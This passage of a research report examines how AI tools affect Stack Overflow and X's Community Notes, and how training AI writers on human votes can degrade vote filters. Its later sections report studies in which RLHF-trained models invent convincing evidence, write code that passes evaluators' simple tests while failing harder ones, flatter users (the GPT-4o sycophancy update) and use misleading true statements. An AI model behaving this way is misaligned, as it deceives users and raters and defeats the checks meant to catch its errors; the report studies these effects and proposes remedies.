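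Chatbots that write no notes may also draw people away from the programme. In a study by Zhou and Hou, reported by Indicator, requests for notes, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below their expected levels in the three months after X introduced Grok. The researchers based those expectations on only the previous three months, so other changes at the time may have contributed. Between March and September 2025, X's users made about 1.4 million fact-checking requests to Grok and another AI tool, Perplexity. Someone who gets an answer that way has less reason to request a note or look for one to rate.

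### The decline of Stack Overflow

The same substitution has affected Stack Overflow much more. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that new questions fell 76%, from 108,563 in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, to 25,566 in December 2024.

ChatGPT probably caused a substantial part of the decline in activity on Stack Overflow. INET Oxford's *ChatGPT led to a 25% drop in activity on Stack Overflow* describes a study in which del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared the site with similar platforms whose users had restricted access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there had fallen by 25% relative to those platforms. Novices and experts both posted less, and user feedback on the remaining posts did not become much worse, so the site was losing good contributions as well as poor ones.

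The 25% estimate covers only the first six months. Other events may have contributed to the later decline, including the 2023 moderators' strike and the 2024 protests over the company's partnership with OpenAI.

In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) report that they could not measure how voting on Stack Overflow changed over time because their data gave only running totals of up-votes. When a site gets fewer questions, it also has fewer answers to judge. If its questions fall from 1,000 a day to 240 and its votes from 5,000 to 1,200, each question still gets five votes on average. But if an AI system then starts answering 1,000 old questions a day, those 1,200 votes must cover 1,240 questions, or about one vote each.

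Kim and colleagues also examined who was leaving. They classed users as "producers" if they had posted at least ten times in the year before ChatGPT's release and at least 80% of their posts were answers. Only 2.2% of users qualified. A year before the release, producers posted about 3.8 answers per person per week. Their output fell immediately after the release, by about 0.22 answers per person per week relative to the previous trend, and then declined further.

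"Consumers", who had mostly asked questions, seemed to move the other way. They posted about 0.18 more answers a week on average, and their answers became more similar to those of GPT-3.5. But the number of consumers who answered any questions fell from 7,308 to 3,413, so the average rose partly because the least active ones stopped answering. Askers also accepted a smaller share of consumers' answers and a larger share of producers' answers than before.

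Losing the people who write answers is a concern for a site that relies on votes, because they are probably best able to catch subtle errors. But they may keep voting on answers after they stop writing them.

### What happened after the ban

Critics of Answer Assistant expected AI answers to drive experts away. If such answers were the main reason experts left, Stack Overflow's ban on them should have helped to keep experts. *Unraveling the Impact*, a study in *Information Systems Research*, compared activity on Stack Overflow with activity on a Reddit programming forum before and after the ban. Stack Overflow's users posted fewer questions and answers after the ban, and fewer people contributed for the first time, but the answers were longer, used more complex language and received more up-votes.

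The study attributes the higher votes to better answers, but a simpler possibility is that readers spread the same number of votes over fewer answers. If readers cast 1,000 up-votes on 100 answers, each answer gets an average of ten. If the ban reduces the number of answers to 80 and readers still cast 1,000 up-votes, the average rises to 12.5, even if the answers are no better.

The fall in posting is also difficult to attribute to the ban, which began only five days after ChatGPT's release. Comparing the site with Reddit separates the ban's effect from ChatGPT's only if ChatGPT would have affected both sites equally without the ban, but Pang and colleagues cite research suggesting that Reddit's more social forums held up better. Some of the missing answers were presumably AI-generated, which the ban was meant to remove.

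The researchers checked their findings in two other ways. They used Italy's sudden, temporary ban on ChatGPT as a natural experiment, and they gave 440 participants a hypothetical scenario. In the scenario, participants tried harder to display their own knowledge when AI content was restricted, which supports the idea that a ban makes people put more into their answers. But the Italian ban blocked the chatbot itself, while Stack Overflow only stopped people from posting its output, and answers to a hypothetical scenario may not match what people do on a real site.

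This is weak evidence against the critics' claim. Producers wrote less during the first year of the ban, so banning AI answers was not enough to retain them. But the ban was imperfect, especially after the company restricted its enforcement in 2023, so experts may still have seen enough AI answers to put them off. None of these studies compares experts on a site that publishes official AI answers with experts on one that doesn't.

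### What users say and do about checking

Pang and colleagues surveyed 217 people, 123 of them in Asia, and interviewed 11, only one of whom was a moderator. They recruited participants through online communities, survey-exchange sites and flyers at their institution. The results are therefore useful as a source of ideas but can't show how common an opinion is.

Respondents recalled asking, answering and commenting more before AI tools appeared, and the drop was largest for comments. If this is true more widely, sites are losing people who warn others about mistakes, as the commenter did in the Docker and Razer episode. Most interviewees said they tried AI first for quick questions, and several turned to a community when correctness mattered.

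A few interviewees, including the moderator, imagined an AI agent that would ask the user's permission to post a helpful answer to the community. The answer would be labeled as AI-written and added to an existing discussion or used to start a new one. This resembles the 2022 proposal on Meta Stack Exchange, but the site would receive only answers that somebody had found useful, so voters would have fewer to judge. The user's approval would still be weak evidence that an answer was right. The participants worried that publishing people's conversations with AI could expose private information.

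Opinions about the work involved were mixed. In answers to the survey's open-ended questions, 38 respondents asked for stricter controls on AI content, which would give moderators more work. The moderator said that moderators were already overstretched, and joked that few would refuse extra work if the platform shared some of its income. Other interviewees wanted badges for checking sources and improving old answers.

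Some people already take AI answers to a community. *Credible, Not Always Correct*, a study of AI legal advice on Reddit, found that users did so in 30 of 153 posts. Everyone in the sample had chosen to write about their case on Reddit, so the share among all people who ask AI for legal help is probably much lower. Some posters may also have checked the advice elsewhere without mentioning it.

The amount of checking people could expect depended on where they posted. Legal forums averaged 2.5 replies per post and technology forums averaged 38.4, but about 66% of replies on legal forums discussed the substance of the case, compared with 11% on technology forums. On average, a post therefore received fewer than two substantive replies on legal forums and about four on technology forums, where readers had to find them among dozens of others. The 20 most popular posts attracted 82.5% of all replies,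 so many people received almost no help.

AI can worsen the shortage of voters by making contributors more productive. Qiu and Shan found that people who used AI to write Stack Overflow answers posted almost 17% more of them per day, according to the University of Florida. If every answerer did this and the number of votes stayed the same, a site with five votes per answer would have 4.3. But the users who chose to use AI may have been more active anyway, and the mental effort of relying heavily on AI reduced participation.

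### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Automatic screening before people vote has the strongest evidence. In June 2026, the largest stream of posts that X offered to AI writers contained 682,889 posts. The Community Writer first used a model to predict which posts would get a note that X would show, and kept 17% of them. Its AI writers drafted notes on 76,787 posts. Further automated checks let through notes on 8,981 of those posts, and X showed notes on 946. Without those last checks, raters would have faced notes on more than eight times as many posts from this stream.

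The Community Writer produced 52% of the notes shown while using only 22% of all ratings. Part of this efficiency comes from deleting weak notes after a few ratings, and Miller and colleagues did not run an unscreened version for comparison. Still, screening on this scale saves raters a lot of work.

Screening also discards some posts where people want a note. Before the first model made its selection, the stream included 73.4% of the posts on which X showed a human note. Afterwards it included 55.8%, so the model had discarded about a quarter of those in the stream. The screening mainly predicts what raters will approve, so it saves votes but doesn't necessarily make the notes more accurate. UQ's validator does screen for correctness, but it rejected three-quarters of the right answers in its test.

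X limits each AI writer account to 500 notes a day, but this doesn't cap the total demand on raters, because one operator can use several accounts. The Community Writer did this in June and submitted notes on about 1,400 posts a day. To cap the total, a platform would have to limit each operator, or all AI writers together.

A platform can also approve more answers with the votes it already has. Laprevotte tested a rule that compares a note's ratings with those of notes X has shown before, instead of requiring a score that also depends on how many people voted. On past data, the rule would have shown 35,945 more notes without any new ratings, and these were about as good as the notes that only X's own rule had shown. If X kept rechecking the added notes as more ratings arrived, 22,351 would remain. This is promising, but a live trial could give different results because showing a note changes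 who sees and rates it.

Routing voters to the notes or answers that most need them is a natural response to such uneven attention. However, the R Street Institute's estimate of how many more notes X would show with routing is a projection, not a trial result. X already gives its top human writers priority in the notifications that ask people to rate notes. Those writers also tend to write better notes, so it's unclear from their success how much the notifications help. X could find out by sending extra raters to a random half of the notes that have too few ratings.

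Rewarding people for checking has the least evidence behind it. Stack Overflow for Agents awards reputation for verification but has not shown that this improves accuracy. Community Notes has scored raters since 2022, and newcomers must earn a minimum score before they can write notes. As *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains, raters gain points when their ratings match a note's eventual status and lose points when they don't, which may encourage them to vote as they expect others to.

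The rule could even penalise the most useful raters. Suppose a note contains a subtle error that only one rater in 20 notices, and X later shows the note. The raters who missed the error gain points, and those who caught it lose points. A platform could avoid this by scoring raters on notes that experts had already checked, but it would need to find experts to check them.

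## Using the votes to train the next AI writer

A platform can use volunteers' votes both to decide whether an answer appears and to help train the AI system that writes later answers. This training can make the AI more accurate, but it also makes the votes less informative, because the AI learns to write what voters approve, including the kinds of mistake they miss.

### From votes to rewards

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's judgements of AI answers, often by asking which of two answers is better, and train a second AI model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. The AI writer then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many reward models use the same Bradley–Terry formula that LMArena uses to rank AI models, but they assign a strength to each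 answer rather than to each AI model.

Votes are attractive training data because sites already collect them. Early work on AI assistants used Stack Exchange scores as preference data, with mixed results. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward model based on Stack Exchange up-votes led an AI system to write longer, lower-quality answers.

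### How training can weaken a vote filter

In the filter model, a share *p* of candidate answers are right, and voters approve right answers at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*. Training on votes changes both *p* and *b*.

Suppose 70% of an AI writer's answers are right, 10% are wrong but convincing, and 20% are wrong in ways that most voters notice. Voters approve 80% of the right answers, 90% of the convincing wrong ones and 15% of the other wrong ones, so b, the share of wrong answers that voters approve, starts at 40%. In each round of training, one voter judges each answer, and the developers train the writer to reproduce the mix of answers that voters approved.

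| Rounds of training | Right answers (p) | Wrong answers approved (b) | All answers approved | Right answers among those a five-person majority publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 40% | 68% | 86% |
| 1 | 82% | 71% | 78% | 85% |
| 2 | 84% | 86% | 81% | 84% |
| 10 | 68% | 90% | 83% | 67% |

The first round of training makes the writer much more accurate, but mostly by removing errors that voters would have caught. Before training, a majority vote raised accuracy by 16 percentage points. It added only three points after one round and nothing after two.

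In this example, p rises only while a is greater than b, and b passes a in the second round. Further training then makes the writer less accurate, but voters keep approving more of its answers, so a developer who tracked only approval would miss the decline.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result of this kind. RLHF gives an answer with reward r a weight of e^(βr), where β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. If a share s of the original answers has some trait, training changes that share by

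s(1 − s)(W₁ − W₀) / W

Here W₁ is the average weight of answers with the trait, W₀ is the average weight of the rest, and W is the overall average. In the example, the weights are approval rates. Convincing errors have a weight of 0.9, the other answers average 0.656, and the overall average is 0.68. The first round therefore raises the share of convincing errors from 10% to 13.2%.

Shapira and colleagues apply the result to sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

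The researchers then had an AI model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies made the winning reply more likely to be sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. Training on approval can therefore improve or reduce accuracy, depending on which answers the reward favours.

### Rewarding agreement between opposing camps

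Li and colleagues proposed a variant of RLHF for Community Notes called reinforcement learning from community feedback. Ordinary RLHF often relies on a small group of paid judges. In the proposed variant, a reward model would predict how several types of rater would judge a draft note. The system would then use these predictions to calculate the note's expected bridging score, which would serve as the reward.

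Suppose three-quarters of raters lean left. The reward model predicts that one draft will get an average rating of 0.9 from the left and 0.3 from the right, and that another will get 0.7 from both. Training on plain approval would favour the first draft, which averages 0.75 over all raters compared with 0.70 for the second. If the score gives the two sides equal weight, as the bridging score roughly does, the first draft gets only 0.60 and training favours the second.

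Training AI writers to earn high predicted scores would discourage notes that appeal to only one camp, but it would still reward a mistake that convinces both. To keep the writers from settling on bland notes, Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding novel styles and approaches.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) applies reinforcement learning from community feedback to research, using citations instead of votes. A preference model learns to predict which of two items the research community received better. Citations are plentiful and come from experts, but researchers also cite work because it is famous or to criticise it.

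### Collaborative Notes

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes and began using raters' comments to revise AI-written notes. When a top human contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Automated checks reject drafts that contain spam, have an unusual style or get a low accuracy estimate from an AI model, and Grok can retry up to ten times. Contributors then rate the note and can suggest changes in their own words. Grok decides whether to write a new version, and the note locks after two weeks without a change.

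These comments change the text of one note and don't necessarily train the underlying model, but they show what an AI writer does with detailed human feedback. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* examined all 19,146 versions up to 5 May 2026, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. About 40% of the suggestions were challenges to a claim, 21% were about whether the post needed a note, 16% were requests for more context, and 5% were objections to the use of AI.

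Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source and 31.3% of those that proposed wording edits, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement. This looks like a sensible way to choose, although nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing independently verifiable.

The final versions scored higher than the first drafts on average, though few notes improved steadily. In an analysis of 285 revisions, adopting a suggestion that challenged a claim was associated with a gain of 0.085 in the bridging score, about a fifth of the 0.40 that X requires to show a note. Edits to the wording were associated with almost the same gain, 0.081. Whether a suggestion was verifiable made no significant difference.

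These associations don't prove that the suggestions caused the gains. The group of raters also changed between versions, since only 41% of those who rated the first version returned for the second. The researchers did not check the notes' accuracy, so a higher score could reflect a corrected fact or more agreeable wording.

### The Community Writer

The Community Writer uses past ratings much more extensively. One of its two writing models, CN Grok, is a version of Grok trained further on what people previously found helpful. The other, Grok 4.20, follows detailed written instructions instead. Besides the models that select posts and delete failing notes, Miller and colleagues describe two other steps that use ratings or their outcomes. The validator that predicts helpfulness picks the best of up to three drafts from each writing model. A customised version of Grok then predicts whether X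 will show the note, and another check compares the note with 100 recent notes that X showed and 100 that raters rejected or the system deleted.

The system also checks a note's evidence by having an AI model compare screenshots of the post with screenshots of the pages the note cites. If the note says a photograph is out of context, for example, the cited page must show the same photograph. This check could catch a persuasive note with an irrelevant source, but it applies only to posts with images or video.

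Miller and colleagues attribute the 86% growth in shown notes to AI writers in general, so that figure does not measure the effect of training on ratings. They also estimate that a rating on a Community Writer note has a 29% chance of contributing to a shown note, compared with 17% for a rating on a top human writer's note. Rating Community Writer notes therefore produces more shown notes per rating, though those notes are not necessarily more accurate.

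The system already produces data that could show how training on ratings affects accuracy. On a random 10% of posts, it can submit a Grok 4.20 note alongside the CN Grok one if both pass the checks. Fact-checkers could compare these pairs without knowing which model wrote each note. If CN Grok got better ratings but made more errors, that would be strong evidence that training on ratings had taught it to persuade raters. But both models' notes go through the same approval-based checks, so the comparison could miss errors that those checks favour.

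### Experiments on training for approval

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to detect. In the reading task, an AI model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run tests. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

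Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. The evaluators also approved many more of the wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

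These rates are direct estimates of b. In the first row, b rises above one half, and above that level a simple majority no longer filters out wrong answers. If five such evaluators voted independently, their majority would approve 33% of wrong answers before RLHF and 77% after it.

On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tend to try. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of those but typically failed the evaluator's first test.

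The reading results have a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage. The AI writer saw only a shortened version. In about 86–88% of cases, that version lacked the information needed to answer the question. Training could therefore still reward plausible arguments, but it could hardly reward correct answers.

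Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment based on Chatbot Arena votes with a newer AI model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they again withheld the information that had been missing but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human evaluations or run a corrected version of the programming experiment, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

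The critique greatly weakens the study as evidence about well-run RLHF. But vote filters could have a flaw similar to the one in the study's set-up. A rater who judges a note without opening its sources has much the same information as a reward model that never saw the passage. Training on such ratings would reward notes that sound well supported. If raters check the sources, the corrected experiment suggests that training on their ratings could make the writer more accurate.

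Later experiments found similar side effects with other kinds of approval. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). On questions about politics, these increases ranged from about 4% to 10%.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small AI models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Training reinforced whichever version was preferred by most of an audience of 20 simulated people with different personalities. Harmful behaviour such as misrepresentation or disinformation increased in nine of ten comparisons. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other.

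Real people also preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so training with a simulated audience had made the pitches more appealing to real people. GPT-4o measured the harm, though human evaluators checked its reliability.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with a public product. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

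OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The button-based reward was therefore one of several likely causes of the sycophancy, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated their effects.

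OpenAI's tests before the release also relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, collected from a small number of users who tried the update. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were good. It had no specific test for sycophancy then, and later added one to its release process.

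A question site could repeat this mistake by training an AI writer on votes and then judging the new version by its score. Holding back some votes from training would show whether the reward model predicts voters' judgements, but not whether those judgements are right.

### Keeping approval tied to accuracy

The most direct remedy is to reward correct answers instead of popular ones. When Wen and colleagues did this, accuracy improved and approval of wrong answers rose much less than under ordinary RLHF. But on the reading task, the model's explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. A site that ranked AI writers by votes might therefore rank a persuasive writer above a more accurate one.

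Correctness is easiest to reward in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a set of tests can check the answer, but the tests must be thorough. In the programming experiment, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests and learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. Stack Overflow for Agents could base a reward on its reports of whether a solution worked, but this would encourage solutions that work on the first try and fail later.

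For subjects without such tests, experts can check a random sample of answers and keep the results out of training. If one version of an AI writer is 97% accurate and the next is 93% accurate, checking about 460 notes from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot of work for volunteers but a small task for a company that publishes hundreds of notes a week.

More diverse raters would help if they noticed different errors. El and Zou's simulated audience had 20 personalities, but the same AI model played all of them and may have missed the same falsehoods in every role.

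Shapira and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that people who rate answers to their own questions will reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they may share any mistaken belief in the question. If they are right, a question site should give the asker's green check mark less weight in training than other people's votes.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. If W₁ and W₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, and W₁ is larger, the penalty divides the weight of every agreeing answer by W₁/W₀. Training then leaves the share of agreeing answers unchanged. To apply the penalty, developers need a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and the model may learn flattering phrases that the detector misses.

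AI critics could help raters find errors before they vote. Carro and colleagues' debates made people more accurate, which suggests that seeing both sides can make votes better training data. But if developers train the critic by rewarding it for changing raters' minds, it may learn to make sound notes look wrong. It would be safer to reward it for finding errors that an expert or a test later confirms.
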